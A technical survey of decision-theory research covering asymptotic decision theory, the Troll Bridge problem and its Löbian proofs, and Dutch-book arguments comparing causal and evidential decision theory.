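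In the proof, the agent seldom uses an embedder that clearly fails a filter, because a trader could profit by betting against its use. Any embedder the agent uses must score about as high as the true one. The filter comparing cdt with edt links that score to what the embedder returns for the agent itself, and the reality filter links this to what the agent actually gets.

The theorem still requires a finite list. If the list grew, it would have to grow slowly, since many small errors can add up, and δ would have to shrink faster to compensate. Appel thought the biggest obstacle was guaranteeing that the true embedder passes. Its mismatch with reality approaches zero, but perhaps so slowly that no computable tolerance would be guaranteed to let it through.

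In a comment on the follow-up, Demski questioned how much of ADT remained after the new filters were added. A logical inductor's ordinary conditional expectations can serve as an embedder, and this embedder always passes both filters. Any other embedder that passes can differ from it only about actions the other embedder doesn't recommend, so none can score higher. Demski knew of no example in which the repaired ADT did better than the agents it was meant to replace.

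The repair has a drawback in Newcomb's problem when the predictor uses the agent's own market and can't foresee its exploration. Taking one box pays $1,000,000 in the embedder that links the prediction to the choice. But the agent actually expects $1,000,000 × p given that it takes one box, so the tightened reality filter rejects this embedder unless p is very close to 0 or 1. The embedder that holds the prediction fixed passes at every value of p, and its argmax agent takes both boxes. The theorem then guarantees only that ADT does about as well as an agent that two-boxes.

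## 2018 to 2019: the Troll Bridge problem

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow up the bridge, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. In Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), the agent gets +10 for crossing safely, 0 for not crossing and −10 if the bridge blows up. An agent that uses the chicken rule becomes certain that the troll would blow up the bridge, so it refuses to cross, even though it seems that an agent with sound logic could.

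Sam Eisenstat, a collaborator of Demski's, worked out the mathematics. It first appeared, without the troll, in his *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, as the counterexample to Garrabrant's idea of judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a repaired version of the idea, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. Adding the troll made the problem easier to follow and more general, since what counts as a "bad reason" can differ for each kind of agent.

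### The proof

The first agent is a version of modal UDT, so it takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. If it proves nothing useful, it stays where it is. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano Arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The argument takes place within PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
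3. The agent's code lets it cross only if PA has proved that crossing yields +10 or 0.
4. PA has now proved two different utilities for crossing, so it also proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA can retrace the successful search that made the agent cross, so it also proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.

So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can prove this implication, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves B outright. The agent finds the proof of B and a proof that staying yields 0, so it stays. (Demski's version made the two suppositions in the opposite order and applied Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem.)

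The last step depends on the troll. A reader of Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) objected that the same reasoning would show that crossing implies 1 = 2. But if PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2 and the agent crosses, it follows only that PA proves 1 = 2. Applying Löb's theorem would require 1 = 2 itself to follow. In Troll Bridge, the loss does follow, because the troll causes it if PA proves a contradiction.

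This agent's refusal is understandable. It acts only on proofs, and it could never prove that the bridge is safe, because a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up. Eisenstat traced this certainty to a step that reasons backwards, from the agent's crossing to the proof search that must have caused it. The step is logically valid, but it doesn't match what people normally mean when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed. Cutting the arrows in a causal graph prevents such reasoning, but Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logic.

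### An agent that can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities might be expected to do better. It could accept a small chance that its logic is inconsistent and cross anyway. Demski's second agent follows these rules:

```
if P(cross) = 0:      cross
if P(not cross) = 0:  don't cross
otherwise:            take the action with the higher expected utility
                      (don't cross if they are equal)
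```

The first two lines are a chicken rule for probabilities. The agent gives probability 1 to anything provable and 0 to anything refutable. The troll now blows up the bridge if the first line causes the agent to cross.

Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. Since staying looked better, the agent must have crossed because P(cross) was 0. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, which makes B true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable, so the agent refuses to cross.

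The argument does not depend on the size of the loss. The agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. With a gain of 10 for crossing safely, crossing would be worthwhile unless the agent were more than about 99.99999% sure of an explosion. The proof makes it completely sure, whatever probability it had given to the consistency of its logic. Refusing is a mistake by the agent's own standards, since if its logic is consistent it could cross and receive 10.

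### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Random exploration looks like an obvious cure, since an agent that sometimes crosses should discover that the bridge is safe. Demski argued that exploration is a form of the same rule, and set out four versions:

1. If the agent proves that it won't take an action, it takes it.
2. If an action has probability 0, the agent takes it.
3. If an action has probability below ε, the agent takes it.
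4. The agent takes the action at random with probability ε.

The first two are identical if the agent gives probability 0 to exactly those statements it can refute. The third extends the rule to actions so rare that the agent's estimates for them, even when defined, are probably poor. The fourth replaces the unpredictability of the agent's own probabilities with randomness from outside. In each case, the agent takes an action for a reason other than its expected results, which is what the troll punishes.

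An agent with consistent logic never acts on the original chicken rule, but an exploring agent does sometimes explore onto the bridge, and the troll then blows it up. The proof still carries over. Suppose B is provable for some round, and the agent crosses on that round. It knew that crossing would yield −10 and staying would yield 0, so it crossed either to explore or because P(cross) was 0. The troll punishes both, so B is true. This shows that B's provability implies B, so B is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent concludes that a deliberate crossing would also end in an explosion.

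An agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 on nearly every round, before it finds the proof and stops. After that it crosses only when exploring, and the bridge explodes each time, so its new experience fits the proof. Demski left out the full argument for this case in 2019. The earlier sketch in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* depends on the market's beliefs being nearly consistent by the time the proof appears, and Demski had not checked that sketch in detail.

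An ordinary reinforcement learner, which updates its estimates from rewards and proves nothing about itself, can avoid this failure. If it starts with a low estimate of crossing, a troll that punishes exploration can stop it from learning to cross, since every crossing it tries goes badly. But if its starting estimate is high enough, it crosses deliberately, receives 10 and keeps crossing. A harsher troll could also punish any crossing not justified by a record of safe ones. No agent could then build up such a record, so avoiding the bridge would be the right response. In the original problem, the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, even though it could cross safely.

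This distinction answers part of Appel's defense of exploration in *Musings on Exploration*. Appel argued that the problem is unfair because it punishes experiments, which any agent needs in order to learn cause and effect. A troll can target almost any method of exploring. For instance, if an agent adds a bonus to actions it knows little about, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is large. This is a good reason not to blame exploration when an agent with a poor starting estimate fails to learn, but it doesn't explain why an agent with a good estimate and a long record of safe crossings should change its mind.

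### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent was reasoning sensibly when it refused to cross. If it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so crossing would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

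Demski compared this reasoning to that of a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player thinks that only bad players endanger their queen and that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, so the player rejects the winning move. The player should work out what the move leads to before treating it as a sign of incompetence. The smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to EDT, has the same structure. In it, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. An agent following EDT refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though smoking itself does no harm.

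The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably distrust a risky move. Demski conceded that someone who already has evidence that a move is typical of their bad days can reasonably expect to make more mistakes after it. The error is to reason in a circle, judging a move bad only because mistakes will follow and expecting those mistakes only because the move is bad.

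The proof-based agent arguably has reasons apart from the circular argument to suspect the bridge, since it never takes risks and could never prove that the bridge is safe. The probabilistic agent is a stronger example because it can cross as a calculated risk, so its certainty comes entirely from the circular argument. An observer who had read the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge could reasonably expect an explosion, but the agent is still deciding whether to step onto it.

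Some supporters of proof-based decision theory accept the first agent's reasoning completely and say that its choice does control whether PA is consistent. Demski regarded this claim as the main point of disagreement. In his view, whether Troll Bridge counts against their theory depends almost entirely on whether the claim is unreasonable.

Another objection is that the proof depends on an arbitrary detail, the agent's default action. If the proof-based agent crossed whenever its search found nothing, it could cross without proving anything, and step 3 would fail. Demski answered that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on its default, and that the troll can be changed to also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Then, if B is provable and the agent crosses, it does so either by default or because PA is inconsistent, and the result is −10 in both cases. The same change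 works for a probabilistic agent that crosses when its options are tied. The agent no longer appears to control arithmetic, but it still rejects crossing because of a circular argument.

Adjusting the troll to the agent is open to the objection that some troll could defeat any agent. Another commenter suggested defining a bad reason as crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, and argued that no sensible agent could then cross. Demski replied that such a troll punishes every agent whose counterfactuals don't follow proofs, and so assumes that counterfactuals should follow proofs, which is the question at issue. The troll should punish only what supporters of the theory being tested would call a bad reason. This makes Troll Bridge a family of problems, one for each theory. They differ from "evil" problems, which punish an agent whatever it chooses, because here the agent would do well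 if it crossed for the reason its own theory recommends.

### Ways across

When the post appeared, Sauer objected that an agent that was confident but not certain of its own consistency would cross, because crossing had positive expected utility. Demski replied that this uncertainty doesn't help an agent that becomes certain of whatever it proves, and later added the probabilistic version to show this.

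A later commenter asked what "provable" means for an agent with limited time. If it means provable in PA, the agent might cross because it hasn't found the proof. If it means provable within the agent's own search, the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. But Andrew Critch proved a bounded form, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates under weaker assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs. Suppose the system can prove, for every large enough length limit k, that a proof of P within that limit would make P true. Then P has a proof within the limit once k is large enough.

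Limiting the proof search therefore doesn't reliably avoid the problem, although a search that skips some proofs might miss the harmful one. In Eisenstat's version without the troll, the harmful proof is also short. Its length grows only as the logarithm of n, where n is the maximum length of the proofs the agent searches. This also weakens the suggestion that the agent should notice where its reasoning is heading and stop, because it would have to stop very early and its beliefs need time to become reliable.

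Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), the most detailed attempt to get a logical inductor across the bridge, came before Demski's full account. Paul Christiano had doubted the 2017 sketch and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90% of the starting wealth trades to make the agent cross. Appel worked this out for a version where the agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion.

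In a standard logical inductor, the rich trader probably fails. The inductor limits each trader's bets by how much the trader could still lose, but a bet on a proved statement can't lose, so the limit no longer applies. If a proof appeared that crossing leads to an explosion, even a poor trader could bet enough on it to overwhelm the rich one. The agent would then believe the proof and not cross. This provides the step from a proof of B to the truth of B that Löb's theorem requires.

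The same loophole undermines Garrabrant's argument that a rich trader could make an agent take the $5 forever. If the theorem prover proves that taking the $10 pays $10, a small trader can bet an unlimited amount on that and outweigh the rich trader. Appel suspected that the order in which proofs arrive could then lead any logical inductor to take either the $5 or the $10.

Appel's remedy was to cap the number of shares a trader can buy or sell at once, even when the bet is safe. A rich trader called the "enforcer" then buys shares in a good result from crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and spends all its money before the price falls below 50.5 cents. While the enforcer still has money, the expected value of crossing is at least 0.505, compared with 0.5 for staying. A proof that the bridge would blow up couldn't immediately push the price below 50.5 cents, so the agent would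 still cross. The step from "B is provable" to "B is true" therefore fails, and the harmful proof never appears.

The enforcer's money should last because it profits from every safe crossing and loses only on the rare exploratory ones. Appel didn't prove this, but relied on a conjecture that a gambler with unfavorable odds almost never catches up with a much richer opponent, and assumed that news of safe crossings arrives at least as fast as news of explosions. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow fast enough can exploit it. Appel found that the theorems in the original paper still hold, but called the construction "horribly hacky" and expected a proper solution not to use exploration.

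The result shows that not every agent that learns from proofs has to refuse to cross. But whoever gives the enforcer its money has to decide in advance that crossing is good. Demski objected in 2021 that the method works by keeping the agent's beliefs slightly inconsistent with its proofs. Removing the inconsistency would improve the beliefs by every ordinary standard but make the agent's decision worse.

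Löb's theorem might also fail for agents that never become certain. In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Demski credited Eisenstat with observing that the theorem doesn't hold if "provable" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 0.95". Its proof requires that a reasoner who accepts both P and "if P then Q" also accepts Q. If the first two each have a probability of 0.95, the probability of Q could be as low as 0.90, which is below the threshold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies whether agents keep their properties over time, and uses the fact that probabilistic reasoners escape a related Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem still applies to the probabilistic agent in Troll Bridge, because that agent gives its theorems a probability of exactly 1.

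*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) looks for rules of belief from which Löb's theorem doesn't follow. Giving up the theorem has a drawback, because the theorem also allows programs that can read each other's code to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Demski later proposed blocking the proof by giving the agent counterfactual expectations that don't have to follow its proofs. A commenter warned that the troll could adapt. If the counterfactuals come from another system X, the troll can blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the original argument works inside X. Separating X from the agent's proof system therefore isn't enough if X reasons about itself as PA does.

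Dropping the chicken rule would stop the Troll Bridge proof but bring back the spurious proofs the rule was meant to prevent. Those are much more common, and Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent can't get rid of them by learning or thinking more. An agent that keeps the rule avoids them but refuses to cross the bridge. Demski thought researchers might have to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard. The alternative was to find another way to rule out spurious proofs, perhaps through a full theory of logical counterfactuals.

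## 2019 to 2021: Dutch-book arguments about counterfactual credences

The repaired version of asymptotic decision theory let an agent act on a model of its world only if the model's counterfactual and conditional expectations roughly agreed. Appel needed that condition for a proof. Demski argued that something similar should hold for any agent, because an agent whose counterfactual expectation cdt(a) and conditional expectation edt(a) differ for an action a will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose it money.

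A series like that is called a Dutch book. In the usual example, someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Each purchase looks fair to the buyer, but together the tickets cost $1.20 and return $1. Philosophers use such cases to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Demski applied the method to beliefs about what would happen if an agent took an action. The argument is against CDT in the broad sense, so it also applies to theories that track logical dependence.

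### Buying a bet and selling it back

Suppose an agent is choosing among several actions, including a. It expects a utility of 8 if it were to take a, so cdt(a) = 8. Conditional on taking a, it expects only 5, so edt(a) = 5. Just before choosing, it assigns probability 0.1 to taking a.

A bookmaker offers a bet that pays 8 − U if the agent takes a, where U is the utility the agent gets from its original problem. If the agent does anything else, the bet is void. The agent hasn't started choosing yet, so it treats its own action as one more uncertain event and values the bet as it would a bet on the weather:

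P(a) × (8 − edt(a)) = 0.1 × (8 − 5) = 0.3

The bookmaker asks for 0.2, and the agent buys.

As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers 0.1 to take the bet back. Every action now comes in two versions, one in which the agent keeps the bet and one in which it sells, and the agent ranks them all by counterfactual expectation. If it were to take a and keep the bet, the bet would pay 8 − cdt(a) = 0 on average. If it were to take any other action, the bet would be void. Keeping the bet therefore looks worthless whichever action the agent considers, and selling brings in 0.1, so it sells. It has paid 0.2 and received 0.1, and it no longer has a bet. It is down 0.1 whatever it does in the original problem. (If edt(a) is the larger of the two, the bookmaker sells a bet that pays U − cdt(a), and the rest is the same.)

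A bookmaker who knows more than the agent can make money from any agent, so a fair Dutch book must not depend on inside information. In this argument, the bookmaker uses only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which the agent also knows, and never has to guess which action the agent will take.

The scheme so far does not work on an agent that looks ahead, because such an agent can see that it will sell the bet for 0.1 and so has no reason to pay 0.2 for it. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski's first version of the argument, which was online by January 2019, fixes this by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. During the choice, the agent will then agree, in return for 0.1, to owe the bookmaker 8 − U if it takes a. It expects that promise to cost it 0.3, for a net loss of 0.2. Buying the first bet for 0.2 cancels the promise and reduces the loss to a certain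 0.1, so an agent that looks ahead buys it.

The first version used a problem called Death in Damascus. Death's appointment book, written weeks in advance and never wrong, names the city where the agent will be tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it dies if it is in the named city. Under causal CDT, the agent can't change what is in the book, so if it thinks the book is equally likely to name either city, each seems to offer a 50% chance of survival. As part of the choice, the bookmaker offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives, for an apparent expected gain of 0.5. Once the agent has chosen, it is sure that Death foresaw its choice, so it will sell the bet for 0.5. It loses 0.5 overall, even though all it learned between buying and selling was its own decision.

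### When the agent knows what it will do

The agent will pay at most P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)| for the bet, so the bookmaker can take no more than that. If the gap between cdt(a) and edt(a) is 3, the limit is 0.3 for an action with a probability of 10%, 0.03 at 1%, and 0.000003 at one in a million. The bookmaker can't simply raise the stakes to compensate, because large bets could change what the agent chooses. On the classical view, any sure loss is a failure of rationality, but the standard for logical inductors rules out only unlimited losses to efficient traders. A bounded agent could meet that standard and still hold odd views about its rarest actions for a long time.

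The argument fails when the agent gives action a probability zero, because the agent won't pay for a bet it is sure will be void, even if some convention supplies a value for edt(a). Demski tried reversing the scheme. Suppose the bookmaker pays the agent 0.1 to hold a bet that pays 7 − U if it takes a. With cdt(a) = 8, that bet has an expected value of −1 if the agent were to take a, so the agent ranks "take a and pay 0.5 to cancel the bet" above simply taking a. But the agent takes some other action and keeps the 0.1, so the bookmaker loses money. Demski still counted it against the agent that it would rather take a and be cheated than just take a, though this odd preference loses the agent nothing.

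This lets defenders of CDT accept the argument while conceding little. A deterministic agent that ranks its options may be able to work out which will rank first. It then gives that action a probability of 1 and the others 0, and the argument requires CDT and EDT to agree only about the action it takes. In Newcomb's problem, someone who is certain to take both boxes already agrees with EDT about what that pays. They disagree about what taking one box would pay, but the bookmaker can't exploit that disagreement. Defenders do concede something in Death in Damascus, where an agent that knows it will stay has to accept that staying would be fatal, which causal CDT was not supposed to imply.

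Demski replied that realistic agents seldom know exactly what they will do. A logical inductor, for instance, isn't usually certain which of its own expectations will turn out highest. Demski also pointed out that philosophers use CDT to judge the choices of all agents, including those who don't follow it. They treat EDT the same way when they use the smoking lesion against it, since an agent that really followed EDT would be hard to place in that situation. If CDT is supposed to give good advice to agents that are unsure of their own actions, it is fair to test it with a Dutch book against such agents.

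The argument still needs a reason why an action should have positive probability. Demski had often invoked epsilon exploration for this, but came to prefer a weaker condition. If an agent with sound logic uses the chicken rule and never assigns probability zero to anything it hasn't disproved, all its actions have positive probability without random draws. However, those probabilities could be tiny, and the bookmaker's profit would then be tiny too.

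Alex Mennen objected that the source of the probability matters. Suppose the agent prefers another action, b, and takes a only when a random draw forces it to, on 10% of rounds. It buys the bet for 0.2. On the other 90% of rounds it takes b, sells the bet back and loses 0.1. On the exploratory rounds it still holds the bet, which pays 3 on average, for a profit of 2.8. Overall it gains

0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.19

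per round, so nobody has Dutch-booked it. Mennen added that the agent would keep the bet on exploratory rounds even if it could choose to sell. Its cdt(a) is an estimate of what happens when it chooses a deliberately, and on those rounds it hasn't.

Demski conceded that this agent isn't exploited, but argued that it should still sell by the standard of CDT. That argument works only if taking a deliberately and taking a by accident count as the same action. Mennen's distinction between them matters because the exploring agents that learned to take both of Newcomb's boxes failed by treating them as the same.

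An agent may also be unsure of its action because it expects to learn something before choosing. Mennen argued that the bookmaker must then specify which estimate the bet uses. If the bet uses today's cdt(a), the agent may have a different estimate by the time it chooses and see no reason to sell. If the bet uses the later estimate, the agent won't buy, because it would profit only by taking an action that looked worse than another at the time, and it knows it won't do that.

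A similar defence is that the agent learns something between the two trades in Demski's scheme, because when it considers action a it supposes that it takes a. Demski answered that supposing something isn't learning it, and that the agent observes nothing new between the offers. Even new information wouldn't excuse the loss. An agent may reasonably sell a bet at a loss after bad news, but this agent sells the bet whichever action it considers. It shouldn't buy a bet if it can tell in advance that it will want to sell at a loss no matter what it learns.

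### Bets that change the choice

Betting on your own action can give you a reason to take it. Demski's argument assumes that the bets don't change the original choice, and that splitting a into "a and keep" and "a and sell" doesn't change the total probability of a. Ordinary Dutch-book arguments usually make a similar unstated assumption, for example that betting on rain doesn't make rain more likely. When a commenter raised this problem, Demski suggested multiplying every payment by something like 0.001, so that the bets could change the choice only if two actions were almost exactly tied.

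Appel tested the first version of the argument on a case where this is harder to arrange. An agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. A cosmic ray hit lowers its utility by 1,000 and can push it onto the right path. The agent prefers the left path and almost never takes the right one unless a ray hits it. So cdt(right) is about −10, but edt(right) is about −1,010, because taking the right path is evidence that a ray has hit the agent.

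Appel reasoned that the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right to exploit this gap. It could charge 1 and pay 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. But going right then brings 12 − 10 − 1 = 1, which is better than going left. The agent now goes right on purpose, so being on the right path is no longer a sign of a ray, and edt(right) rises to equal cdt(right), closing the gap before the bookmaker can use it. Appel concluded that the argument applies to problems like Death in Damascus but not to every disagreement between the two expectations.

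Demski replied with an example that uses much smaller bets. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Beforehand, the agent can pay one millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right because of a ray. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the agent buys it. While the agent is choosing the left path, the bookmaker offers it a tenth of a millionth to give up that payout. The agent reasons that if it were to go left, it could not be on the right path, so it values the payout at nothing and sells. It has lost nine tenths of a millionth, and neither bet was large enough to affect its choice.

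This rescues the argument, but the gap between the two expectations comes from an assumption in the second trade. The agent assumes that choosing left means ending up on the left, ignoring the possibility that a ray intervenes. A commenter on the revised argument, discussing a similar case with a seizure, suggested treating the output of the agent's decision procedure as its action and the accident as part of the environment. The agent would then know that even after choosing left it has a one in a million chance of being pushed right, so it wouldn't sell insurance worth two millionths for a tenth of a millionth. Choosing right would also no longer be evidence of a ray. The two expectations would agree without any change to the theory of counterfactuals.

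### Adversarial Offer

Philosophers were working on a related argument over the same period. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale called Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Buyer and seller both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

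The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller's prediction was wrong. The buyer pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, an expected loss of $0.25, so a buyer who follows EDT declines.

Under causal CDT, the buyer can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it uses its present estimate of what is in each box. The seller left at most one box empty, so the two probabilities of finding money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The buyer therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. It pays, but once it knows which box it has bought, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. In the terms used above, edt is −$0.25 and cdt is at least +$0.50.

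The buyer loses money only on average, and EDT and CDT disagree about how to compute averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a version in which the loss is certain. Charging the buyer a small fee to undo the purchase might not work, because a buyer who foresaw paying it wouldn't buy. They added an earlier decision instead. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is set for Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20.

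On Monday, the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as a future event to predict. It knows that it will buy a box and that the box will probably be empty, so it expects to lose $0.25 and pays $0.20 to avoid that. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The loss comes from using CDT on Tuesday, since an agent that used EDT on Monday and knew it would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

### What randomising changes

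The seller has to predict the buyer, so an obvious defence is to be unpredictable. If the buyer chooses by tossing a coin that the seller can't foresee, it finds the $3 half the time and makes an average profit of $0.50. But the buyer has to be very unpredictable, because a seller who is right even 55% of the time can profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects a gain of at least $0.05 from one of them, and the seller makes an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale. People are not good at being this unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program can't be unpredictable to a seller who has read its source code.

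Under CDT, the buyer also has no reason to prefer tossing the coin, because a toss is a mixture of the two purchases and its causal expected value is never higher than that of the better one. The buyer is at best indifferent, and a buyer that breaks ties alphabetically keeps losing money. Even without that rule, an extra cent in one box could break the tie.

Ratificationism, a modified version of CDT, does favour the coin. Under this theory, an option is acceptable only if it still looks best once the agent is confident of choosing it. None of the three original options meets this condition. If the buyer expects to take one box, the other looks full, and if it expects to decline, both do. With a coin available, taking each box with 50% probability meets the condition. But a seller who can't predict how the coin will land may still be able to predict that the buyer will toss it. If she leaves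 both boxes empty in that case, the coin fails too. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz favours a similar condition and allows a stable state of indecision when no act meets it. He is unsure what to say about problems that have no stable state either.

In another version of the problem, tossing the coin is a mistake even according to causal decision theory. If the seller empties the boxes on seeing the buyer reach for a coin, the toss causes a loss. The buyer therefore chooses deliberately, and the original problem returns. So random choice protects an agent only from opponents who neither foresee it nor respond to it.

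### The causal decision theorists' replies

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, had published a similar two-stage case in 2014. An agent can press a button, which costs $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and earns $1 if it didn't. Afterwards the agent can bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. An agent that presses and then takes the bet loses $0.50 whether or not the prediction was right. Ahmed argued that CDT requires an agent to do both if it thinks the predictor probably expected it to press.

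Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, answers that such an agent hasn't finished deliberating, since its opinion about the prediction should change as it makes up its mind. Its opinion and choice fit together in three states: it presses and expects −$0.50, it doesn't press and expects $0.50, or it stays exactly undecided and expects $0. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent should settle on the best of these, so it doesn't press and never faces a sure loss. A more permissive version might allow it to press. Even then, Schwarz thinks the pressing state may not be stable, because an agent that was sure it had been predicted to press might not bet on the predictor if it then failed to press.

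This is a good answer to Ahmed's case, which includes a choice that pays well when the predictor foresees it. In Adversarial Offer, no purchase pays well when foreseen, and a buyer who expects to decline then has a reason to buy a box after all.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* gives a more general reply, that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like someone else's. It answers Ahmed's objection that CDT allows a sequence of choices that is worse than another available plan. In Ahmed's case, an opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a second box is empty. The agent must then bet for or against the predictor. Taking one box and betting on the predictor should bring $125, but taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would have brought $50 more, whatever the prediction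 was. Schwarz's reply is that two prisoners who both defect would also have done better with another pair of choices, but neither could bring that pair about. Schwarz adds that the better plan looks best only as long as the agent believes it won't carry it out.

The same defence applies to the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday. If it really can't control what it does on Tuesday, paying to prevent a bad purchase is sensible. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some inconsistency over time is excusable, and that EDT has its own. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an agent using EDT would pay in advance to commit itself to taking one, but would take both once it had seen the money. That agent's choice changes after it sees what is in the boxes, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday except that Tuesday's choice becomes the present one. I think their argument is stronger, because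 the defence explains why the buyer pays on Monday but not why it would make the bad purchase on Tuesday.

EDT isn't generally immune to Dutch books either. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs one for an agent that wakes without remembering whether it has been woken before. The bookmaker knows only what the agent knows, including the colour of the room it wakes in, and the agent accepts the bets even if it understands the whole scheme.

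Other replies modify CDT. On one proposal, the agent follows the policy it would have committed to at the start. It then refuses to pay on Monday, since buying nothing is a better policy, but it still buys a box if the Tuesday sale is the only one. Its choices can depend on trivial details. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Because it had a decision to make before the scan, its policy is to take one box. Without the Thursday decision, it would take both. Alternatively, the buyer could hold a range of probabilities about the boxes and judge each option by the probability least favorable to it. It would then decline Adversarial Offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as one of the modifications worth pursuing.

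Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends CDT by appealing to risk aversion. In a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that share $100. If a predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. If it expected the agent to take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. Under ordinary CDT the agent never takes the envelope, because the boxes are worth $50 on average. Spencer added an earlier choice between a sure $35 and entering a room to face this problem. The agent expects that it would pick the wrong box in the room, so it takes the $35, although it could have gone in and taken the $40.

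Solomon gives the agent a rule that reduces the weight of good outcomes by squaring their probabilities. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and 25% for each box, it values a box at (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25. It prefers the envelope, so it also prefers to enter the room. Solomon acknowledges that an agent sure enough that the predictor expected the envelope will still want a box, and that caution makes no difference in Death in Damascus, where both cities are equally risky. High confidence also reverses the agent's choice in Adversarial Offer. At even odds, the squared rule values a box at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so the buyer declines. Once the buyer is confident that the seller foresaw this, it expects both boxes to be full and wants to buy again.

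Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* gives a stark example of the gap between present and future choices. One of two boxes holds $1 million, and a brain scan has already determined which box the agent will end up taking. The agent can take a box now, or accept $1,000 and take one in five minutes. An agent using causal CDT values a box it takes now by what might be in it, but expects the box it takes later not to hold the million. It therefore refuses the $1,000 and ends up $1,000 poorer than if it had waited.

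### A constraint on counterfactuals

Demski did not have a theorem. The first version of the argument led to a separate question, *When is CDT Dutch Bookable*, about which assumptions would produce a theorem, and the revised version still relies on informal assumptions about bets that leave everything else unchanged. At its strongest, the argument shows that an agent should have cdt(a) = edt(a) for any action that it might deliberately take and to which it assigns positive probability just before choosing. For bounded agents, Demski expected a version that holds in the limit, in which the two expectations converge on any series of actions that an efficient procedure picks out and whose probabilities stay above some fixed level.

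This is a strong constraint, and it has a drawback when others predict the agent. EDT favours one-boxing only if the prediction carries information about the choice that the agent lacks. If the predictor knows no more than the agent, the agent's own beliefs already account for any correlation, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Demski called it unfortunate that a theory that tracks logical dependence must then also recommend two-boxing or leave its followers open to a Dutch book.

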